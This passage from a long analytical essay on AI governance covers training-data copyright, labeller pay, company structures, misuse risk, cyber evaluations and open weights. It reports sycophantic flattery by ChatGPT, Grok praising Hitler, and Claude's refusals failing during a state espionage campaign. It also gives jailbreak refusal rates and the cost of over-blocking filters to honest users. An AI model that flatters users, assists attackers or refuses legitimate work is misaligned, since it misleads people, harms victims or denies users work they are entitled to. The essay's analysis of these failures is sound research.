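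However, more than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies give this work lower priority than building and releasing products. Employees met resistance from managers when an ethical review would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups had even less time for this work because they have to worry about survival. Some developers ran every fairness test in a software toolkit without understanding the tests, then picked some of them to argue that their model was fair. The loan example shows why this is easy.

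Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft. Most of the studies rely on interviews and only two used controlled experiments, so the review is good evidence of what employees say about their work but weak evidence that the products have become fairer. Employees have little reason to invent complaints about their employers, so the finding about priorities is probably sound.

Citing regulation was one of the most effective ways to argue for more resources. Privacy came first in the four surveys that asked practitioners to rank their concerns, and it is also the area where the law has been strictest for the longest time. This supports Mittelstadt's view that principles need enforcement.

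### Books taken without permission

Companies train language models on enormous amounts of text, much of it under copyright. In the United States, their main defence is *fair use*, a rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the copier took and the effect on the market for the original.

*The first copyright ruling on generative AI training* (Lee, 2025) quotes a judge's account of how Anthropic built its library. In early 2021, one of the company's founders downloaded a collection of 196,640 books he knew were pirated. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from a second pirate site, and in 2022 the company downloaded two million more from a third. Lee explains that AI researchers traditionally paid little attention to copyright because academic research is treated leniently and the early models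 earned almost nothing.

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, as was scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought. According to Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026), he compared training to the way people read books, remember their themes and style, and write something new. But he refused to excuse Anthropic's permanent library of pirated copies. A trial over those copies could have cost the company hundreds of billions of dollars, according to The Straits Times' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.9 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* (the headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars).

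Anthropic settled for US$1.5 billion, and a court gave final approval in July 2026. The payment was about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 books (Associated Press, *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude*, 2026). Buying and scanning the books might have cost $20 each, or less than $10 million in total, so pirating them cost more than 150 times as much.

Not paying for the books may still have been a good bet. In 2021 Anthropic was a new company with little money, and buying millions of books would have taken a long time. It had to pay only years later, when it could afford to. If the start-up had failed, authors could have collected hardly anything. If its founders had seen a one-in-ten chance of the company ever being worth suing, the expected penalty would have been $150 million, payable only if they had become rich. A scrupulous rival would have had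 to pay for its books at the start, whether or not it succeeded, and users of its chatbot couldn't have told that the books were lawful.

The law on training itself is still unsettled. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports that two days after Alsup's decision, another California judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta against thirteen authors because they had produced no meaningful evidence that AI would flood the market for their books. He also warned that such copying will often be illegal. In September 2026, OpenAI asked a New York court to declare its own training fair use.

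The first appeals court to consider AI training ruled against the developer that same month. ROSS Intelligence had built a legal search tool to compete with Westlaw, which Thomson Reuters owns. According to The Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026), Thomson Reuters refused to sell ROSS a licence, so ROSS got material based on Westlaw's case summaries through a third party. ROSS could have trained its tool on the court opinions, which are free. The National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* quotes the court's reply: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." ROSS has stopped operating, so Thomson Reuters may have trouble collecting any damages.

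Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* cautions that the ruling doesn't settle the cases about chatbots, because ROSS's tool only found existing passages and couldn't write new ones. The judges also disagree about what counts as harm. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) explains that the appeals court counted the licence fees Thomson Reuters might have earned from AI developers. Judge Chhabria considered that reasoning circular, because a copyright owner loses a fee only if the developer needed permission, which is the question the court has to answer.

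A fair use ruling wouldn't show that developers had treated writers fairly. Alsup's comparison with human readers has some force, since nobody pays an author for learning from her book. But a human reader usually buys or borrows the book, and can't then produce competing text for millions of customers. However, a duty to license everything would favour the richest developers, and few writers would receive much. A reasonable minimum is for developers to obtain works lawfully and respect a writer's clear refusal.

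### Websites and personal data

Website owners can refuse by posting a short file called robots.txt, which asks automated programs not to access some or all of the site. In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, published an audit of 14,000 web domains whose text goes into common training sets. Within about a year, owners had closed off more than 28% of the most important sources in C4, one of those sets. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4.

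Website owners can use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers not to copy their sites, but the file can't block them. A developer that obeys it loses some of the best text on the web, while a rival that ignores it can train a slightly better model, and customers notice only the difference in quality. These requests also came late. Companies that had copied the sites years earlier could keep the text, so newcomers that obeyed the requests lost the most.

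Some buyers care where training data came from. Adobe advertises its Firefly image generator as safe for commercial use because it trained the model mainly on licensed pictures, and businesses that fear lawsuits have a reason to pay for that. Fairly Trained, a nonprofit that Ed Newton-Rex founded after resigning from the AI company Stability AI over its use of copyrighted work, certifies models whose developers obtained permission to use their training data. Certification can help customers identify these models, but only if they look for it.

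Copyright doesn't help people who object to the use of their personal information. In May 2025 Meta began training on the public posts of adult users in the European Union unless they objected. Someone who appears in a friend's post may never learn that their information is being used. Anthropic had not trained on ordinary customers' chats by default, but that August it asked those customers to accept new terms with permission for training already switched on. Its main rivals were already using such chats. Anthropic's earlier policy had deprived it of valuable data and had probably attracted few customers.

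### The people who label data

Models also learn from people who sort images, rate answers and mark harmful text. Developers usually hire them through other companies. In 2023 *Time* magazine reported that workers in Kenya had labelled descriptions of child abuse, torture and suicide to help OpenAI build a filter for toxic text. OpenAI paid their employer, Sama, $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home between $1.32 and $2. Several told the magazine that the job had left them with lasting distress.

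Sama said it offered counselling and the $12.50 also covered its other costs. Its wages were not unusual for Nairobi. When it ended the contract early, some workers lost their jobs or moved to lower-paid work. So a developer that responds to bad publicity by leaving can make the workers worse off. Better pay, shorter shifts on the worst material and proper medical care would help them more.

Those improvements cost money. Suppose two contractors bid for a million hours of labelling, and one pays its workers $5 an hour more. Its bid has to be about $5 million higher, for labels that may look the same. A developer that accepts the higher bid has $5 million less to spend on computers, and its customers can't tell the difference. The industry as a whole could easily afford decent pay. Doubling what Scale's marketplace paid out in 2024 would have cost about $500 million. But a contractor that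 doubled its pay alone would probably lose its clients.

Deng and colleagues found some progress in how developers treat data labellers. Early studies described developers who looked down on labelling and paid little attention to the workers' skills or mental health. In more recent studies, several teams had changed pay structures, provided counselling, or drawn up guidelines on fair treatment. But labellers still had tight deadlines and few ways to reach the developers, even when they noticed that their instructions were biased.

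Using contractors also makes it unclear who is responsible for working conditions. In September 2025 *Wired* reported that GlobalLogic, a contractor that supplied people to rate Google's AI answers, had dismissed more than 200 of them during a dispute over pay and conditions. Some raters earned $28 to $32 an hour, while others, hired through further subcontractors, earned $18 to $22 for the same work. Google replied that the raters were not its employees. This was legally correct, but Google designed and paid for the work, so it had more power than anyone else to improve their pay and conditions.

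### Whose values a model follows

A developer's training and written instructions shape what a chatbot says about abortion, how blunt it is with a grieving user and when it refuses a request. In July 2025 xAI added an instruction that its chatbot, Grok, should not shy away from politically incorrect claims. Within days Grok was praising Hitler. xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction, but nobody outside the company had any say in either change.

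Market pressure also influences a model's values. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, even when they described harmful plans. The company had given more weight to users' thumbs-up ratings, and people tend to like praise. A developer that trains its model to disagree when it should may lose customers to a more agreeable rival.

Developers' values aren't a reliable substitute for the public's. One survey in the review by Deng and colleagues found that AI practitioners were more likely than the public to put fairness first, while the public leaned more towards safety and privacy. Developers also make value judgements when they decide what to build. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) point to OpenAI's definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That goal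 treats unpaid work, such as caring for a parent, as less important. They argue that when only large companies promote their visions of AGI, whose values prevail depends on who has power.

Abiri (2024) argues in *Public Constitutional AI* that a company can't solve this problem by writing a better constitution for its model. Published principles show outsiders the company's aims, but not why the model gave a particular answer, and they don't come from a political community that can debate and change them. He proposes that citizens write a constitution through hearings and assemblies, and that every frontier model in their country be trained with it. Unlike Anthropic's experiment with public rules, this constitution would bind all developers, so none could gain customers by ignoring it.

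His proposal assumes that training can reliably make a model follow written principles, which he admits is unproven. A state could also write the constitution without consulting anyone. China has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023. Or a majority might impose its religion on everyone else's chatbot. The most defensible arrangement is probably a short set of publicly agreed limits, with users free to choose among different models within them.

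### Foundations, trusts and shareholders

Some developers have tried to build their purpose into the company's legal structure. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation. In Delaware, where many American companies register, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to make such a company honour its social purpose, so the people the purpose is meant to help can't. A company can also give up the status, as xAI did in 2024. That change became widely known only when CNBC reported it in August 2025.

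OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a commercial arm and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days he was reinstated and most of the directors were leaving. The board had full legal authority but couldn't use it against the employees and investors the company depended on.

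In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation and removed the caps on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, worth roughly $130 billion at the time, and kept the power to appoint the company's directors. After negotiations with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI agreed that directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding questions of safety and security.

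Whether OpenAI's nonprofit foundation benefits from having shares instead of a claim on profits above the caps depends on how much money OpenAI makes. If a first-round investment of $10 million grew to $5 billion, the foundation would have received $4 billion of it under the cap, whereas the investor can now keep everything. If profits stay below the caps, the foundation is better off with its shares. It has promised an initial $25 billion for health research and for protection against AI's risks. However, when the arrangement began, nearly the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company it supervises, so they were mostly supervising themselves.

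Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to choose a growing share of the company's directors, and eventually a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they are better placed than a company's executives to accept a loss for the public's sake. But when Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The trust can therefore resist a few impatient investors, but it might not be able to resist if nearly all of them opposed it.

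### Ethics teams and whistleblowers

Companies can also weaken their ethics staff without abolishing any rules. In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) uses "ethics suppression" for cases in which ethical oversight formally exists but has little effect on decisions. He describes how this can happen at a company in a hurry, even if nobody there is hostile to ethics. Reviewers can only advise, deadlines leave them too little time, and responsibility is spread over so many departments that nobody has to answer an objection. Frimpong studied Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft through public documents and press reports, which can show that a team lost influence but rarely prove that competition was the cause.

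Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's ethical AI team, left in 2020 after managers objected to a paper she had co-written on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of superintelligence, but it dissolved the team less than a year later, after both leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". In February 2026 OpenAI also disbanded a small team that explained its mission to staff and the public, and moved the members to other jobs. Closing a team doesn't always end its work, but it leaves fewer people whose main task is to object.

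Employees who can't win an argument inside the company may want to warn people outside it. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although he believed it would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition after the press revealed it, and he kept his shares. Nobody knows how many others stayed silent, but their silence left the public with less reliable information about the risks.

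A California law that took effect in January 2026 forbids the largest AI developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic risk, roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety incidents. General employment law already covers people who report crimes. Neither does much to help a contractor who labels violent images and wants to describe working conditions that are cruel but legal.

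### Companies that paid for their principles

Critics often dismiss company ethics as publicity, and sometimes they are right. Mittelstadt points out that a developer can sign a code with no enforceable duties and improve its reputation immediately without giving anything up. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement doesn't refute the charge, because the company paid it under threat of a ruinous trial. Better evidence would be a company giving up something it could have kept, with no strong reason to expect a return.

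Google accepted such a cost in 2018. After thousands of employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, it decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons. The decision was more than publicity, since Google gave up real business. But in February 2025, less than seven years later, Google removed the promise from its principles, and its executives cited global competition for leadership in AI.

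Anthropic had a contract with the US Defense Department worth up to $200 million. In February 2026 the department insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to lift its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The government told federal agencies to stop using Claude and declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, which Anthropic challenged in court. Within hours of the government's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits. Anthropic's refusal also won it admirers, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's American app chart. But Anthropic could hardly have counted on that when it risked a much larger loss of government business.

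## Protection against misuse

Anthropic could argue with the Defense Department over how the department would use Claude because the department stated its demands openly, but Anthropic can't do the same with a criminal who opens an account and hides his plans.

*Misuse* requires a person who causes harm on purpose, unlike an accident or an AI system acting on its own. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on how the company prepared its GPT-6 Astra model for release, also separates malicious users from a model that takes unauthorised actions by itself.

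The line between accident and misuse is harder to draw when a user is careless. Suppose a landlord tells an AI agent to wipe an old server, forgetting that a clinic in his building keeps its medical records there. The agent obeys and deletes the records. The landlord is partly at fault, but this is an accident because he didn't mean to harm anyone. Now suppose the agent warns him about the records and he tells it to carry on, since moving them would be a nuisance. He still doesn't want to hurt the clinic, but he has knowingly chosen the harm, so it makes sense to call that misuse. A clear warning is a useful test because it stops a careless person but not a determined one. ChatGPT has a similar check. If OpenAI's monitoring software pauses a task, the user may have to review the model's action before the task continues.

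### What a model adds

A chatbot that repeats a library book's description of a poison adds little harm, because a poisoner could have read the book. The *marginal risk* of a model is the harm it makes possible beyond what the same people could have done without it. If 10 of every 1,000 would-be forgers succeed without AI and 14 succeed with it, the model adds four successful forgers per 1,000.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks it was reasonable to answer worries about early AI systems by saying that anyone could find dangerous information with a search engine. This answer gets weaker as models improve at turning scattered research into advice a person can act on, which he points out is much of what an outstanding scientist does.

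Marginal risk also depends on who is using the model. Nielsen describes Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists. Its leaders wanted to bring about the apocalypse, and the cult attacked people several times with the nerve gas sarin and other weapons. It killed dozens, though one historian writes that the police later found enough sarin to kill over four million. The cult had money and the intent to kill but seems to have lacked skill. A model that supplied the skill would have made the cult much more dangerous, even if it added no risk from the billions of people who would never attempt such an attack.

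Developers can abuse this measure by counting their rivals' models among the things a criminal could already use. The fairer comparison is with a world that has none of these models. The standard that a system be no worse than what it replaces is open to similar abuse.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

The best way to measure marginal risk is to give some people a model, withhold it from others and compare how the two groups do. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a Massachusetts laboratory for four hours a day. Their five tasks used a harmless virus and resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

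The researchers split the participants at random. One group could use the internet but no chatbots. The other could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance easily explains a difference of one person. The AI group did somewhat better on other measures. Of that group, 69% succeeded in keeping cells alive and growing, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

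So few people finished that the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks to get a better estimate. The pooled results suggest that AI multiplied the chance of success on the core tasks by 1.3, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.35. If 1,000 novices tried with the internet alone, about 66 would finish. With AI, about 87 would, but anything from 45 to 155 would fit the data.

The main result is weak evidence that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

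The study also can't show how much later models would help. The participants used models from mid-2025, which frequently gave them wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A model that made fewer of these mistakes might help much more. Users could also get better at working with the models, since two in five people in the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

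The trial was in some ways easier than a real attempt, because it supplied a fully equipped laboratory and participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. But it tested only novices, and a trained biologist is better at noticing when a model is wrong. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that models now outperform people with doctorates at writing laboratory instructions and working out why an experiment failed. The trial is a good reason not to assume that models that perform this well will also help beginners do laboratory work, but whether they help experts remains an open question.

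### Cyberattacks

The evidence is stronger for cyberattacks, because a model can carry out much of an attack itself and doesn't need manual skill. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group of hackers who used Claude against about thirty organisations worldwide, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic noticed the hackers in mid-September 2025 and is highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored them.

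Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decisions in each attack. State hackers could already break into companies, so Claude mostly added labour. If AI does 80% of the work, the same staff could in principle run five times as many attacks, and at 90%, ten times as many. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing passwords and presenting public information as secret. The figures come only from Anthropic. The company sells Claude for cyber defence, so it has something to gain from showing how capable Claude is, but it also had to admit that spies had used its product.

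AISI measures what models can do by letting them attack simulated networks. One of these, The Last Ones, is a small company network with weak defences. An attack on it takes 32 steps, or roughly 20 hours of an expert's time. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete it, in April 2026. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives the results for an updated version and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, which has stronger defences and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that two models had beaten it, and Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the number of runs:

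| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, updated | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

A typical successful attack on AISI's hardened cyber range cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, which few criminals would find expensive, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a set-up mistake let the models start further inside than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that advises on computer security, said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any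 well-defended organisation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, reports that Astra solved 39% of its hard challenges, up from 17% for Sol, but that neither model solved any from the most difficult category.

AISI considers its result a lower bound, because better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve it. Zero Energy shows what the models can do but not their marginal risk, because AISI didn't measure how much they would help a human attacker. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports recent real-world AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department.

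### Layers of protection

Developers combine several kinds of protection because each one misses something:

| Layer | What it stops | What it costs honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal: the model learns to decline harmful requests | Most open requests for harmful help | Refusals for some nurses, novelists and security staff |
| Filters: separate software checks requests and answers | Harmful exchanges that the model would have allowed | Delays and wrongly blocked work |
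| Identity checks and tiered access: only approved users get the most dangerous abilities | Anonymous use of those abilities | Paperwork, lost privacy, and exclusion of people without a well-known employer |
| Account monitoring: the developer looks for suspicious behaviour and bans offenders | Abuse that becomes clear only over time | Less private conversations |
| Security of the weights: the developer guards the model's files | Theft of the model, which would put it out of reach of filters, identity checks and monitoring | Higher prices and slower improvements |

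In the espionage case, Claude's trained refusals failed, and account monitoring caught the hackers. Anthropic then banned their accounts over about ten days as it found them, but the hackers had already broken into some organisations.

In OpenAI's published tests of trained refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, and Astra refused 91.5%. If people sent Astra 10,000 such requests, about 850 would get past its training. A filter that caught 95% of those would leave about 43. The real number would probably be higher, since a request that gets past the model's training may be more likely than average to get past the filter too.

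Most of the requests a misuse filter blocks are honest, because malicious requests are rare. Suppose 100 of every million requests are malicious, and a filter catches 95 of them but also wrongly blocks 1% of honest requests. It then blocks about 10,000 honest requests, which is more than 99% of everything it blocks. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

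A rival with a looser filter can attract the annoyed customers. If its filter wrongly stops only 0.1% of honest requests but catches only 60 of the 100 malicious ones, its users get about 9,000 fewer interruptions per million requests. Users notice the difference at once, whereas the harm from the 35 extra malicious requests falls on people who may never have used either product. A developer can avoid part of this trade-off by applying stricter rules to some users. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk, so that everyone else gets fewer refusals.

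Securing the weights costs the developer most. OpenAI says that since the Hugging Face attack, raising security standards where it trains and tests models has been very expensive and has delayed its research.

### Holding a model back

Anthropic took a stricter approach with Mythos Preview in April 2026 by not offering it to the public. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations so they could find and fix flaws in important software. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Begins Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI* lists Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation among them. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, wrote in the blog post *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* on the day of the launch that the restriction sounded necessary.

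Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In June the company added about 150 organisations, including suppliers of power, water and health care, in more than 15 countries. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect over 100 million people. Anthropic wanted to release models this capable to everyone, but said it lacked strong enough safeguards and knew of no other developer that had them.

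In September, OpenAI planned a public version of Astra with strict safeguards and kept the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reports that the group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, though OpenAI declined to name the companies. OpenAI planned to admit more defenders later, in stages.

Its approach is better for most honest users, who can use everything except the hacking skills. But the public version still has those skills, and only trained refusals, filters and monitoring keep criminals from using them. If Anthropic withholds a model completely, a criminal would have to steal it before using it. Both companies also decide for themselves who counts as a trustworthy defender, which concentrates power among a few people.

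A restricted release gives defenders a head start only while no comparable model is available elsewhere. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. GPT-5.5 had already matched the first version of Mythos on The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

### The least careful developer

Amodei wrote in November 2026 that whether someone can misuse an AI system "depends on what safeguards its developers put in place". This is true of any one system, but a criminal can choose among many, so he can still get help if nineteen developers refuse and the twentieth agrees.

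Suppose each developer's protection has a 95% chance of holding for a year, meaning that nobody gets serious help from its models with an attack. If the chances are independent, the probability that all *n* developers' protections hold is 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 77% for five developers and 36% for twenty. For twenty developers to reach 95% together, each one's protection would need a 99.7% chance of holding.

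One developer can't do much about this alone. If one of the twenty made its protection perfect, the chance that all twenty protections held would rise only from 36% to 38%. That developer would still bear all the resulting loss of customers and delay to its research.

In practice the chances aren't independent, because developers use similar methods and a flaw in one company's protection may exist in several others. The chance that all twenty hold is therefore higher than 36%, but one discovery could defeat many of them at once. The danger depends on the least careful developer whose model is good enough to be useful, since a careless company with a weak model adds little.

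Nielsen expects that some people will always want models without these limits. He argues that armed forces won't accept a model that withholds dangerous knowledge, and neither will many open-source groups or idealists who value truth above caution. They can also reuse the techniques that make a model safe to make a less safe one. He is writing about superintelligence. Today, few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, so for now it is possible to keep track of them. Many more people can alter a model once its developer publishes the weights.

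### Open weights and the time they leave

A developer that releases a model with open weights permanently gives up most of the layers of protection. It can't monitor or ban people who run the model on their own computers, and it can't take the model back. Those people can also remove the model's trained refusals. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to make an open model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus.

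Some developers barely use the one layer of protection they have left. In July 2026, UK and US government testers examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder reports that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with cyberattacks, though it was well behind the leading American models at them.

In the calculation above, the chance that protection holds is close to zero for an open model, so the chance that it holds for every developer is also close to zero. Safeguards on closed models can therefore only keep an ability away from criminals until an open model has it too. Several groups have estimated how long that takes. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that the best open models had been about four months behind the best closed ones in overall ability since January 2026.

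AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the hacking ability of two Chinese open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with that of earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months before, and V4-Pro matched one from five months before. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI put the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025.

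The lag may be growing again. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3, a newer model, six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index. AISI warned that its result doesn't show whether open models will soon repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. If a lag of four to seven months applied to Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, an open model with similar skills would arrive between January and April 2027.

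Defenders can do a lot in that time, but probably not everything. Programmers would have to repair more than 80 flaws a day to fix the 10,000 from Project Glasswing within four months, or almost 50 a day to fix them within seven. Anthropic says that checking, reporting and repairing flaws is now the slow part, since AI finds them so quickly. Software owners then have to install each repair, and some hospitals and factories run equipment that nobody can update.

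In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh advises organisations to disconnect systems that don't need the internet, fix flaws within hours rather than days, take old equipment offline if nobody can protect it, and keep tested backups. He admits that none of this is new. Organisations that ignored the advice for years may not follow it within seven months, although the danger is now more obvious.

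Biological threats are harder to defend against because the human body can't be patched in a few hours. Governments can require companies that make DNA to check what customers order, stockpile protective equipment, and prepare to make vaccines faster. Nielsen calls such measures, which work outside the AI model itself, the best reply to his worries. He expects them to work well in the short term, but is unsure whether institutions could keep up if AI's abilities suddenly improved.

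Developers still have reasons to release the weights of some models. Open weights let outside researchers examine a model directly instead of relying on what its developer chooses to reveal, and AISI needs them for some of its own safety research. They also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during an attack by OpenAI's agents. A company with its own copy of a model can use it without sending private data to a developer that might also flag the work as suspicious.

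Open models also give their users more independence. A hospital or government that relies on a closed model can lose access if the developer withdraws it or another government intervenes. Anthropic reported that in 2026 the US government ordered it to suspend all access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Nobody can cut off access this way to a copy on the hospital's own computers. Open models are also cheap. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's. Low prices help small companies and poor countries as well as criminals.

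Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that has stopped one attack can go on to stop millions more. A critic named Papadatos, also quoted by The Next Web, thinks this is overstated, because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Each is probably right about some defenders. Hugging Face has skilled engineers who could use an open model during an attack, but most hospitals don't have such staff.

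The case for open weights is strongest when criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, because publishing then adds little risk and the benefits are just as large. If a model has new and dangerous abilities, its developer could keep the weights private until defenders have prepared, and then publish them. Honest users would lose some months of access, but nobody can recall a published model that turns out to be too dangerous. The delay fails, however, if even one developer publishes a comparable model early, because criminals can then use that one.

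## When the conditions conflict

A measure that helps meet one condition can make another harder to meet. For example, a developer that keeps a dangerous model's weights private protects the public from criminals, but it also reserves a powerful tool for itself and the customers it picks.

If a developer has an independent 80% chance of meeting each of the four conditions, its chance of meeting all four is 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or 41%. That figure is only an illustration, because competition tends to make the conditions fail together. Suppose the developer is equally likely to face a mild race, in which it meets each condition 95% of the time, or a fierce one, in which it meets each 65% of the time. The average is still 80%, but the chance of meeting all four rises to about 50%, because the successes cluster in mild races. In a fierce race the chance is only 18%. Overall, the developer is also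 nearly five times as likely to fail all four conditions as it would be if the chances were independent.

Conflicts between the conditions lower the chance of meeting all four. If a developer can meet one only by giving up another, the two tend to fail at different times instead of together. In the worst case, where each condition has a 20% chance of failing and no two ever fail together, the chance of meeting all four is 100% − (4 × 20%), or 20%. So it matters a lot whether better policies could avoid the conflicts.

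### A ban on people who never agreed to it

A worldwide ban on superintelligence might be the surest protection against it, but the ban would have to bind people who want to build or use superintelligence. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes hard caps on the computing power that anyone may use to train and run AI, enforced partly by the chips themselves. Suppose a cancer institute in Lagos wants to train a very large model to design drugs. Its chips would stop at the cap, although some of its patients might die without the drugs. If the ban came from a treaty between the United States and China, Nigerians would have had no vote on it.

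Aguirre would ban very little. He objects to systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, and wants developers to build "Tool AI" that avoids the combination. The institute's model only designs molecules, so it should qualify as Tool AI. But a cap on computing power would apply to large models whatever their purpose, so the institute would need an exemption, and somebody would have to check that it was really designing drugs.

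Some coercion would remain, but drink-driving laws also coerce people, and they are easy to defend because they stop drivers from endangering others.

That defence works only while the danger lasts. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) therefore recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless governments renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should lapse after 19 years. More recently, the international satellite project Intelsat began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. A temporary ban on AI should likewise be easier to accept than a permanent one, though companies might spend its last year stockpiling chips to develop AI rapidly once it ends.

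### Trusted users and the people who choose them

Nick Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is probably the best-known argument for tight control of dangerous technology. According to the hypothesis, if technology keeps advancing, some set of inventions will make civilisation extremely likely to be devastated unless the world changes how it governs itself. Currently, police can't reliably stop people from preparing an attack, and no global authority can make states cooperate when vital interests are at stake. Among billions of people, a few will always want to destroy things.

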